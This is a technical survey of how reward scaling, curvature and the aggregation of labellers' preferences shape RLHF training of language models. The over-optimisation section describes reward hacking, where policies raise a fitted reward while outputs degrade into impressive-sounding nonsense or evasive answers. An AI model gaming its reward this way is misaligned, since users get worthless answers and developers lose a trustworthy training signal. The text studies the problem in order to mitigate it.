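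On the arcsine scale, raising the chance of a correct answer from 1% to 2% is worth about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this a difficulty bias because it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine to the plain average. They also note that a flexible enough policy would answer every question correctly under either objective, so the choice matters only when training stops early or has to trade off success on some questions against success on others.

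Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate the size of the bias. For a given contrast between right and wrong answers, the update is proportional to σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, with the division by σ and to σ² without it. A group with four correct answers out of eight has a σ of 0.5, and a group with one has a σ of 0.33, so the evenly split group gets 1.5 times the weight of the other with the division and 2.3 times without it. On 215,608 maths problems with recorded success rates, the division raises the share of the total weight that falls on extreme prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%. Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong contribute nothing either way, and they make up 44% of groups when there are eight answers per prompt.

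*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) estimates the KL between the reference policy and the best policy when λ is large. With raw rewards, it is about s(1 − s)/(2λ²), where s is the reference policy's success rate. After the division, it is about 1/(2λ²), so training moves the policy roughly equally far on every prompt.

### Whether dividing helps

The main argument for dividing by the standard deviation is that it speeds up training. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, show that when a prompt's reward variance is low, the gradient changes slowly as the policy moves, so training can safely take larger steps. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the steps larger on those prompts. Their proof assumes one correct answer per question and no interference between questions. In their experiments, the division helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no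 statistically detectable difference at 7 billion.

Other tests with automatic rewards gave conflicting results on whether the division helps. In *GDPO* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call software tools with one reward for correctness and another for format. Dropping the division hardly changed accuracy, but the share of outputs in the correct format fell from 76% to 0%. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models predicted the probability of random outcomes. Those trained with the division became extremely overconfident, while those trained without it stayed well calibrated.

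Rewards fitted to human comparisons also contain errors. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each reward as the true utility plus noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the true utilities of a prompt's outputs have a standard deviation of 1.5, noise makes up 0.4% of the variance in reward. On a prompt where the true standard deviation is only 0.05, noise makes up 80%, yet dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards leaves the advantages on both prompts equally spread out. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a similar result for the random error in each prompt's update, whose minimum size is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

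Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, using a Bradley–Terry-style reward model and groups of eight. Dropping the division raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the win rate on a creative writing test from 61.1% to 68.1%. A language model judged both tests. On maths problems whose answers could be checked exactly, the division made little difference, as their account of noise predicts.

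This is the most relevant evidence for RLHF, though it comes from one reward model and one base model. A small score gap can mean that the outputs are about equally good, or that labellers struggled to judge an important difference. Dividing by the standard deviation is harmful in the first case and may be useful in the second, and we can't tell from the scores alone which case applies.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

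Without a KL penalty, the best policy always produces the highest-scoring output, whatever the reward's scale. But the size of the reward gaps affects how quickly training reaches that policy. For two outputs, the gradient with respect to the better one's log-odds is p(1 − p) times the reward gap, where p is its current probability. Training without the division therefore starts out six times as fast on the first-aid question as on the speech, so if it stops early, the speech will have improved less.

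Razin, Wang and colleagues, who proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can be an arbitrarily slow teacher, trace the slowness to reward variance. For a given prompt, this is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two outputs drawn from the policy. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3)

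If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the fitted one. Multiplying all rewards by c multiplies the variance by c², so the researchers put every reward model on a common scale before comparing them. The remaining differences come from how well each model separates the outputs that the policy is likely to produce.

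In the main experiment, an existing reward model called ArmoRM stood in for the true reward. The researchers used it to label pairs of outputs, then trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and outputs from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps in the true reward while keeping its order. They then used each one to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and also trained it on the true reward directly. The table shows five of the seven rewards:

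| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted only to the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Fitted to an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Fitted only to other outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True order, smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the reward that kept the true order of outputs but had smaller gaps between them raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the fitted models even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only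 a handful of reward functions, including one built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so they don't show that accuracy is negatively correlated with the gain in general.

High reward variance speeds up training towards whatever the reward model scores highly. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own reward for every language model tested. It didn't produce the largest gain in the true reward, because it was inaccurate. Razin and colleagues also found that in longer runs on a fitted reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall.

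## What the reward's curvature does in policy optimisation

Changing the KL weight λ can make up for a reward scale that all prompts share, but not for an order-preserving nonaffine transformation, which stretches some gaps between rewards more than others. Such a transformation changes the reward's curvature, meaning how fast the reward grows near the top of its range compared with the bottom. Whether this matters depends on how developers use the reward.

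Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy untrained. It draws n outputs from the reference policy, scores them and returns the one with the highest score, so any two reward models that rank the outputs the same way give the same result. A KL-penalised policy also depends on the spacing. Take the original user and the cautious user, who rank the three replies about South Africa's president in the same order but give "I'm not sure" a utility of 0.4 and 0.63. Suppose the scores equal these utilities and the reference policy gives each reply a third of the time:

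| | Right name | "I'm not sure" | Wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four, either user | 80.2% | 18.5% | 1.2% |
| KL-penalised with λ = 0.2, original user | 94.6% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| KL-penalised with λ = 0.2, cautious user | 85.9% | 13.5% | 0.6% |

Best of four returns the wrong name only if all four samples are the wrong name, which happens once in 81 tries for either user. Under the KL penalty, the cautious user's policy gives "I'm not sure" almost three times as often as the original user's.

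### Ranks have a spacing of their own

Although best-of-n ignores the spacing of the scores, it has a built-in spacing. Write q(y) for the share of the reference policy's outputs that score no higher than y. For y to win, it must be one of the n samples and the other n − 1 must score no higher. If the same output rarely comes up twice, the probability is

n × ref(y) × q(y)^(n−1)

Since q^(n−1) equals e^((n−1) log q), this has the same form as the best KL-penalised policy, with log q as the reward and λ = 1/(n − 1). *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives this result and the correction for repeated outputs.

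The reward log q is steeply curved. Moving from the 1st percentile of outputs to the 2nd adds 0.69, as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th. Best-of-n therefore does more to avoid bad outputs than to find excellent ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes a faulty reward model harder to exploit.

Scoring every candidate takes a lot of compute, so some methods, such as BOND, train a policy to imitate best-of-n with a single sample. The objective in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) also stays the same under any increasing transformation of the reward. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each score with its rank among the reference policy's outputs, on the grounds that only the reward model's ordering then has to be correct.

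The difference in rank between two outputs measures how many of the reference policy's outputs fall between them, not how much more people value one than the other. If the reference policy writes many wedding speeches of middling quality, two speeches that guests would enjoy almost equally can be far apart in rank. A dangerous first-aid answer can rank just below a safe one if few outputs fall between them.

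### The log-sigmoid transformation

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how much the spacing can matter. In its example, people prefer one answer to a reference answer 99% of the time, and another to the same reference 99.9% of the time. Their raw Bradley–Terry scores differ by 2.31, so training multiplies the odds of the better answer over the other by about 10 when λ is 1, and by about ten billion when λ is 0.1.

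The labels hardly support such a large change. The weaker of the two answers would have a 37% chance of winning all of 100 comparisons with the reference answer. Wang and colleagues also argue that if the reference answer is already good, people would see little difference between two answers that both beat it almost every time.

They derive a different reward from an explicit goal. They call an output good if a person would prefer it to the reference answer, and aim for the policy we would get by sampling from the reference policy and keeping only good outputs. By Bayes' rule, that policy is proportional to

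ref(y) × P(y is good)

Raising P to the power 1/λ lets developers control how strongly training favours good outputs. The best KL-penalised policy for a reward u is proportional to ref(y) × e^(u(y)/λ), so the two policies match if u(y) is log P(y is good). Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gives

u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r(reference answer))

For the two answers in the example, the transformed rewards are log 0.99 and log 0.999. Training with λ = 1 now multiplies the odds by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01.

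The transformation needs a reference answer because comparisons determine each prompt's scores only up to an added constant. If we apply log σ directly to scores of 1.5 and 0, the gap becomes 0.49. Scores of 11.5 and 10 predict the same choices, but their transformed gap is only 0.000035, so training would barely change the policy. Subtracting the reference answer's score removes the constant.

The slope of the transformed reward equals the probability that a person prefers the reference answer to y. When y scores well below the reference answer, the slope is close to 1, so differences in raw reward are almost unchanged. When y is preferred 99% of the time, the slope is 0.01. Wang and colleagues recommend a reference answer that is good but achievable for the model, such as one that scores higher than 85% of the reference policy's outputs.

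Transforming the rewards is a choice of objective and doesn't reveal a utility hidden in the raw scores. For example, the raw scores give the same value to an answer that ties with the reference and to a gamble with equal chances of an answer that beats it 99% of the time and one that beats it 1% of the time. The transformed rewards average −0.69 for the sure answer and −2.31 for the gamble, as they would for a cautious user. Some users may be that cautious, but nobody asked the labellers how cautious they were. The choice of reference answer also matters. If the reference is dangerous, people will prefer almost any alternative to it, even when the alternatives differ in important ways.

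In the single-objective experiments, Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 for either helpfulness or harmlessness, on comparisons that Anthropic had collected. They tried many KL weights to compare policies equally far from the reference policy. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one at every distance. It also led to fewer answers in list form and fewer that told users to consult a professional, two habits that the reward models had favoured. Subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, since a constant cancels. Using the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference score of 0 made the results worse.

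A larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 judged these policies. The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller one, so it may share its mistakes. The results are good evidence that the transformation made training more robust, but weaker evidence that it matched what people value.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, tested another concave reward on Gemma 2B, a small Google model. They doubled harmlessness scores below 0, replaced each score r above 0 with log(1 + r), and added an untransformed helpfulness score. A judge model compared the resulting policy with one trained on the plain sum. With ties counted as half a win, it preferred the new policy 61% of the time on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. (The 75% win rate on harmlessness excludes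 ties, which made up 55% of the comparisons.)

They then removed each half of the transformation in turn:

| Transformation of harmlessness scores | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves | 61% | 52% |
| Low scores doubled, high scores unchanged | 57% | 59% |
| Low scores unchanged, high scores flattened | 57% | 27% |

Flattening the high scores made the policy slightly more harmless but reduced its helpfulness by more. Without the doubling, the policy mostly dodged questions. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also used a threshold of 0 for every prompt, even though the comparisons don't give the scores a common zero across prompts.

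### Near-unanimous preferences and the KL penalty

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, describe RLHF in terms of win rates instead of utilities. Their general objective is

average of Ψ(P(y over y′)) − λ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

Here the policy generates y, and y′ is a comparison response drawn from a fixed distribution. Ψ, which can be any non-decreasing function, assigns a value to each win rate.

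RLHF corresponds to taking Ψ to be the logit, Ψ(P) = log(P / (1 − P)). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logit of a win rate is r(y) − r(y′). Its average over the competing responses y′ is r(y) minus a constant, so maximising the average logit is the same as maximising the average reward. On this scale, raising a win rate from 50% to 73% is worth as much as raising it from 99% to 99.63%.

The logit has no upper limit, so the problem of infinite scores returns. If every label favours A over B, the best policy never produces B, however large λ is. This can easily happen by chance in small samples. If 80% of people prefer A, three labels will all favour A 51% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF, unlike DPO, has some protection because its reward models underfit their data and so give finite scores.

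Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), removes the logit by setting Ψ(P) = P. An output's score is then its average win rate against the rivals, which can't exceed 1. Like DPO, IPO trains the policy directly on comparisons, using the loss

(log-odds gain − 1 / (2λ))²

The log-odds gain is how much training has raised the log-odds of the chosen output over the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. DPO's loss keeps falling as this gain grows, whereas IPO's loss falls only until the gain reaches its target and then rises.

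Suppose there are two outputs, with the reference policy and the rivals split evenly between them. We can pick a λ for each method so that both produce the better output 75% of the time when 75% of people prefer it. This takes a λ of 1 for RLHF and about 0.23 for IPO:

| People who prefer the better output | RLHF policy produces it | IPO policy produces it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 61% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
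| 99% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 90% |

Doubling both KL weights changes the bottom row to 100% and 75%. When preferences are unanimous, the penalty still works under IPO but has no effect under RLHF.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with three possible outputs and no language model. When one output won both of its comparisons, DPO ended up always producing it at every λ they tried. When an output had no wins, DPO drove its probability to zero. IPO stayed near the reference policy when λ was large.

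### The cost of removing the logit

IPO's spacing of outputs also depends on how win rates relate to utility. If the link function were a straight line, an output's average win rate would be a positive affine transformation of its utility, and IPO's spacing would be right. If the link is logistic, IPO compresses large gaps. Suppose 99.99% of people prefer a safe answer to a dangerous one, and 90% prefer a polite answer to a curt one. Under the logistic link, the first utility gap is 4.2 times the second, but under IPO it is only 1.25 times. This compression protects the policy from a few careless labels, but it also hides real differences in the strength of preferences. We can't tell from near-unanimous labels which effect matters more.

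*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives an explicit formula for IPO's best policy, which shows that IPO's scores also depend on the rivals. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds, A beats C 99% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. It follows that A beats B 92% of the time. If C is the only rival, the IPO scores of A and B differ by 0.09. If B is the only rival, they differ by 0.42. The raw score gap is 2.40 in both cases, because the rival's score cancels. When preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, changing the rivals can change which of A and B scores higher.

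Someone therefore has to choose which rival outputs to compare against. Calandriello and colleagues propose a version of IPO in which both outputs come from the policy as it trains. They prove that the solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no other policy would do better against it than it does against itself, after the KL penalties. This removes the dependence on an old dataset, but training then needs fresh judgements of the policy's outputs, which in practice come from a trained preference model.

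Because its target for each pair is fixed, IPO can also reach zero loss on a pair while the policy still favours the worse answer, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows. With λ at 0.1, the target is a log-odds gain of 5. If the reference policy favours the worse answer by 1,000 to 1, a policy that meets the target still favours it by about 7 to 1.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that the loss also controls only the ratio between two probabilities. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers a probability of 10% each and the target ratio is 9 to 1. Probabilities of 18% and 2% meet the target, but so do 0.9% and 0.1%, with the remaining probability going to outputs that nobody has judged.

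### Bounded rewards in later experiments

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a bounded reward with an ordinary reward model and reinforcement learning. Their reward is

σ(r(y) − r(reference answer))

averaged over one or more answers sampled from the reference policy. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, this is the output's win rate against those answers, so it has the same curvature as IPO's score. Unlike the log-sigmoid, it flattens at the bottom as well as the top. Improving an output's win rate from 0.1% to 1% barely changes the sigmoid reward, but it adds 2.3 to the log-sigmoid reward.

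The main experiment trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples. The table shows how often a judge model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred each policy's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 to those of the model before reinforcement learning, after adjusting for length. A policy that had learned nothing would score 50%.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0% |
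| Score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

The sigmoid did best, but rescaling came close. At any point in training, rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 is a positive affine transformation, so it doesn't change the curvature. It does shrink the gaps between rewards relative to the KL penalty, whose weight was only 0.005. Much of the improvement over raw scores probably came from this smaller scale. Raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate, which fits this explanation. Clipping failed, so bounding the reward isn't always enough.

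The low figure for the log-sigmoid is consistent with Wang and colleagues' results, because they tuned the KL weight and compared policies at equal distances from the reference policy, while Fu and colleagues used one KL weight for the whole comparison. Curvature did seem to matter in longer runs. In a second pass through the data, the rescaled reward's win rate fell while the sigmoid's held up.

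The benefit also depended on the model and the training algorithm. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, PPO with raw scores collapsed for Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B but not for Qwen3-4B-Base. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards, and Fu and colleagues suspect that large rewards make the critic unstable. The sigmoid made less difference under GRPO, which has no critic and already divides rewards by their standard deviation. On Qwen3-4B-Base under GRPO, raw scores finished with a slightly higher win rate than the sigmoid, about 84% to 81%. Overall, the sigmoid did little to improve the best policy found during a run, but made it easier to stop training before the policy deteriorated.

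### Training with the wrong link function

A fit with the wrong link function also gives the reward the wrong curvature. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, tested how this affects training on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. A program that knew the true return compared pairs of runs, making errors according to either a logistic link or a straight-line one. Three of the five training methods assumed a logistic link throughout:

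- RM+PPO fits a reward model and optimises it with PPO.
- Online DPO applies DPO to fresh comparisons.
- ZPG makes a small random change to the policy's parameters, uses the link function to estimate how much the return changed, and takes a step of matching size.

The other two need no link function. Sign-SZPO, the method that Zhang and Ying propose, also makes random changes but uses only which version won. An evolution strategy keeps whichever version of the policy wins. The table shows the average return of the final policies over 50 runs:

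| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM+PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |

With the wrong link, ZPG lost 22% of its return on HalfCheetah and 8% on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO lost 3% and 2%. This is consistent with a wrong link harming methods that rely on it. But the evolution strategy, which assumes no link, also lost 22% on Hopper, so some of the decline may have occurred because the linear program's comparisons were less informative. RM+PPO did badly even with the right link. Zhang and Ying found that its policy scored well on the fitted reward while its true return fell, which suggests poor generalisation rather than wrong curvature.

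They also explain that with the wrong link function, ZPG's steps still point in the right direction but have the wrong size. The losses therefore come more from less stable training than from a change in which policy is best. The robots' environments were almost deterministic, and the spacing of utilities matters more when outcomes are risky.

Methods that use only wins can also favour a policy that usually wins by a little but sometimes loses by a lot. Zhang and Ying address this in their proof by having the judge compare the average returns of two batches of runs, and the guarantee improves as the batches grow. They acknowledge that people may not be able to average many runs accurately. Their experiments compared single runs, which worked because the outcomes varied little.

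### Over-optimisation

Training can keep raising the fitted reward after the outputs have started to get worse, which is called over-optimisation or reward hacking. In the standard early study, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a synthetic "gold" reward in place of people's judgements. According to Fu and colleagues' summary, the study showed that optimising the fitted reward harder can lower the gold reward.

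Their own experiments show the same pattern in newer models. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on raw scores, the fitted reward rose steadily between about 1,700 and 4,200 steps, while the win rate fell from about 68% to 52%. With the sigmoid reward, the win rate fell only to about 62%. In the PPO runs, a request for slides about chips in aerospace produced a meaningless string of impressive-sounding technical words. A user who asked whether the Caribbean or Las Vegas was cheaper got a long description of Caribbean beaches and no prices.

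Labellers would have no trouble ranking these outputs below ordinary answers. The reward model had put them in the wrong order, and this kind of error can ruin a policy even if curvature plays no part. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's outputs are worthless nonsense that the reward model scores above everything else. It ranks the other 99% correctly, and their true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average true value of the best of n samples is then

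0.99^n × n / (n + 1)

| Samples | Chance of returning nonsense | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 0.00 |

No increasing transformation of the scores would change these figures. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the average true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, so it can rise and then fall, as it does here, but it can't rise again.

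The reward model in this example ranks 98% of randomly drawn pairs correctly, since only about 2% of pairs contain exactly one piece of nonsense. Its held-out accuracy would be high, yet selecting hard enough on its scores gives almost the worst possible result. A low average error on the reference policy's outputs does not guarantee a good policy, because optimisation selects for the rare outputs where the errors are.

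Curvature affects how much damage such an error does under a KL penalty. Suppose nonsense scores 10 and every other output scores about 0. With λ at 1, training on raw scores raises the share of nonsense from 1% to 99.6%. Training on the sigmoid reward, with an ordinary output as the reference answer, raises it only to 1.6%, because nonsense still ranks first but its lead is now at most 0.5. A smaller λ weakens this protection, and at 0.1 the share of nonsense reaches 60%. The sigmoid would limit the rise of an excellent answer just as much, so its success in training doesn't show that people's utilities level off in the same way.

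Fu and colleagues also measured where the fitted scores stop being reliable. The reward model's predicted win rates roughly matched the judge's up to about 80%, but higher predictions were a much weaker guide to actual quality. Predictions above 80% come from large gaps between raw scores, and comparisons provide little information about how large those gaps should be.

Developers can tell the two kinds of error apart by asking people to compare the trained policy's outputs with lower-scoring ones. If people prefer the lower-scoring outputs, the reward model ranks them in the wrong order, and labels on the policy's own outputs can help correct it. If people agree with the order but dislike how often the policy risks a guess, the spacing between the scores is probably wrong, and more comparisons of the same kind may not correct it.

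## One utility fitted to people who disagree

If 75% of labels favour answer A over answer B, one inconsistent person could have produced them all, or three quarters of people may prefer A while the rest prefer B. The Bradley–Terry model treats the labels in both cases as noisy readings of a single utility. RLHF datasets pool labels from many people, so fitting one score to them also combines their conflicting preferences, using a rule we can derive.

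### The fit ranks by Borda score

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled choices ranks outputs by their Borda scores, no matter how people disagree. An output's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against another output drawn at random. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the corresponding voting rule in the 18th century, which gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it.

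To prove this, suppose that each output has its own free score s, and that every output faces rivals z from the same pool. At the best fit, each output's predicted wins equal its observed wins, so

Borda score of y = average over z of σ(s(y) − s(z))

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of s(y) for every output, so the output with the higher Borda score must have the higher fitted score. A penalty on large scores, which keeps them finite, adds another term that increases with s(y), so the result still holds.

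Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Zermelo's 1929 work. Bradley and Terry, Ford, and two later writers on tournaments restated it, all assuming that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the results. In 2009, Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda voting in nearly the form above. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) brought the link to RLHF, applying it to any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity.

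*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a favourite colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. If everyone judges every pair, red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2. The fitted scores are 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green, so the model predicts that people choose red over blue 58% of the time, although 60% of them prefer blue.

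The fit puts red first because all five people prefer it to green, while only three prefer blue to green. It would still put red first if the three people who like blue best cared much more about the choice than the other two, even though blue would then have the highest average utility as well as majority support.

They could get their way by lying. If they said they preferred green to red, red would have 4 wins, green 5 and blue 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda voting is well known for rewarding this kind of misreporting, so labellers who want to influence a model have a reason to lie.

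### The ranking depends on the rivals

When everyone shares one utility and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the choice of rivals doesn't affect the ranking, because an output with higher utility is more likely to win against any rival. When people disagree, the choice of rivals can affect the ranking. Without green, blue would beat red by 3 votes to 2.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how small a change in the rivals can matter. Two equally common types of people give three answers these utilities:

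| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Suppose the first two answers are equally common as rivals. The second answer has the highest Borda score if the third makes up 2% of rivals, but the first does if the third makes up 4%. These results already assume unlimited labels, so more data would not help.

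The ranking also depends on the choice sharpness β. When all three answers are equally common as rivals and β is 1, the first answer ranks highest. If everyone's β falls to 0.5, the second answer overtakes it, even though nobody's utilities have changed. But for a single person, β only sets the unit of the scores.

To see how common such reversals might be, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how much different political groups valued each response. Changing how often each response served as a rival could change the Borda ranking on 306 questions, about 20%, and the top response on 136. On half of the affected questions, shifting 23% of the sampling probability between responses was enough. These were survey answers, and the utilities came from a model of how people choose, so the 20% is only a rough guide to how often this would happen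 with chatbot outputs.

In practice, near-duplicates can make the mix of rivals uneven. Suppose we add three shades of blue that people can hardly tell from the original, so comparisons among the blues split evenly. The original blue now has 13.5 wins and red has 13, so blue comes first. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and the number of versions may have little to do with what people want.

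Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit isn't robust to adding near-duplicate outputs, however close they are to existing ones. They also trained reward models on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of labeller, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates to the dataset changed the highest-scoring descriptions from those about romance to those about art.

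Their remedy gives less weight to outputs in crowded regions. Each output's weight is the share of the space of possible outputs that lies closer to it than to any other output in the data. If the space is a unit square and the data contain three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1) gives those two points a combined weight of 0.42, so the other two corners lose little weight. With this weighting, the scores for the three Paris topics hardly changed when near-duplicates appeared.

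The weighted fit still ranks outputs by a Borda score, but it compares each output with rivals that represent the space of outputs instead of the sample. Developers must decide what that space is and how to measure distance in it. If the measure puts two medical answers close together because they differ only in dose, the fit would treat them as near-duplicates. Procaccia and colleagues say that their case study doesn't show how often duplicates cause problems in real datasets.

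### Compromise answers and divisive ones

Borda scores favour answers that many people find acceptable. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of people strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
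| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Wins against medium | 49.7% | – | 49.7% |

The medium summary narrowly beats each of the others, so it gets the highest fitted score despite having the lowest average utility. Halpern and colleagues write that this tendency selects answers that no group strongly objects to, but can also favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

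### How strength of preference gets lost

The loss is easiest to see with a single option that people can take or leave. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, consider a population in which 70% of people gain 1 from the option and everyone else loses a larger amount. If that loss is 4, average utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so the option is bad on average. With a β of 1, the pooled win rate is

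0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−4) = 51.7%

and the fitted score is the log-odds of that rate, +0.07. The fit recommends the option.

| Loss to each of the 30% | Average utility | Pooled win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 59.2% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 54.8% | 0.19 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 51.7% | 0.07 |
| 100 | −29.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |

Someone who loses 4 already rejects the option 98% of the time. A loss of 100 can raise that only to about 100%, so it barely changes the labels. If we could average each person's log-odds, we would get −0.5. Pooling the labels instead averages the probabilities, after the logistic curve has compressed the strong preferences.

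Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Their labels train it to mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and seriously harms the students who need the money.

They also prove that when people choose without errors, an output's Borda score is its average percentile across people. Its percentile for each person is the share of outputs that person values less, which can't exceed 100% however much they value the output. This cap limits the influence of a few people with extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues note could be a good thing.

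Even when people disagree, the fit ranks outputs by average utility if each person's departures from that average are independent across outputs and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every output. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because people disagree far more about one kind of content than about the rest.

### The most decided people get the least weight

Aouad and colleagues work out how much each person counts when utility is a weighted sum of features. Write X for the difference between two outputs' features, w for one person's weights and b for the fitted weights. If X follows a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the condition that predicted wins match observed wins becomes

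(average of σ′(X·b)) × b = average over people of [(average of σ′(X·w)) × w]

The slope σ′ equals p(1 − p), the variance of the choice, where p is the probability of choosing the first output. The fit therefore gives the most weight to people who choose at random and the least to those who are nearly certain.

One of their counterexamples shows the effect with two features, which we can call accuracy and caveats. Half of the population gives accuracy a weight of 2 and caveats a weight of −1, and the other half gives them weights of 0 and 1. The average weights are therefore 1 for accuracy and 0 for caveats. If the features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the average variance of choice is 0.141 in the first half and 0.207 in the second. The fitted weights are then proportional to 0.28 for accuracy and 0.07 for caveats, so the fit rewards caveats even though people are, on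 average, indifferent to them.

In this Gaussian model, a person's total influence on the fit levels off as their utilities grow, because the weight on those utilities shrinks in proportion. Someone with a typical utility gap of 10 has about 1.9 times as much influence as someone with a typical gap of 1. Aouad and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the fit ignores the most decided people altogether in the limit. The levelling off matches the example of the 30%, whose votes still count when their losses are huge but count for no more than a firm no.

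### Why more labels don't reveal the average

Suppose an option gives 70% of one population a gain of 1 and the other 30% a loss of 4, while in a second population it gives everybody a gain of 0.07. In both, people choose the option 51.7% of the time. If each label comes from a random anonymous person, the two datasets look the same however large they are. But the option lowers average utility in the first population and raises it in the second, so any method that uses only these labels must misjudge the option in one of them.

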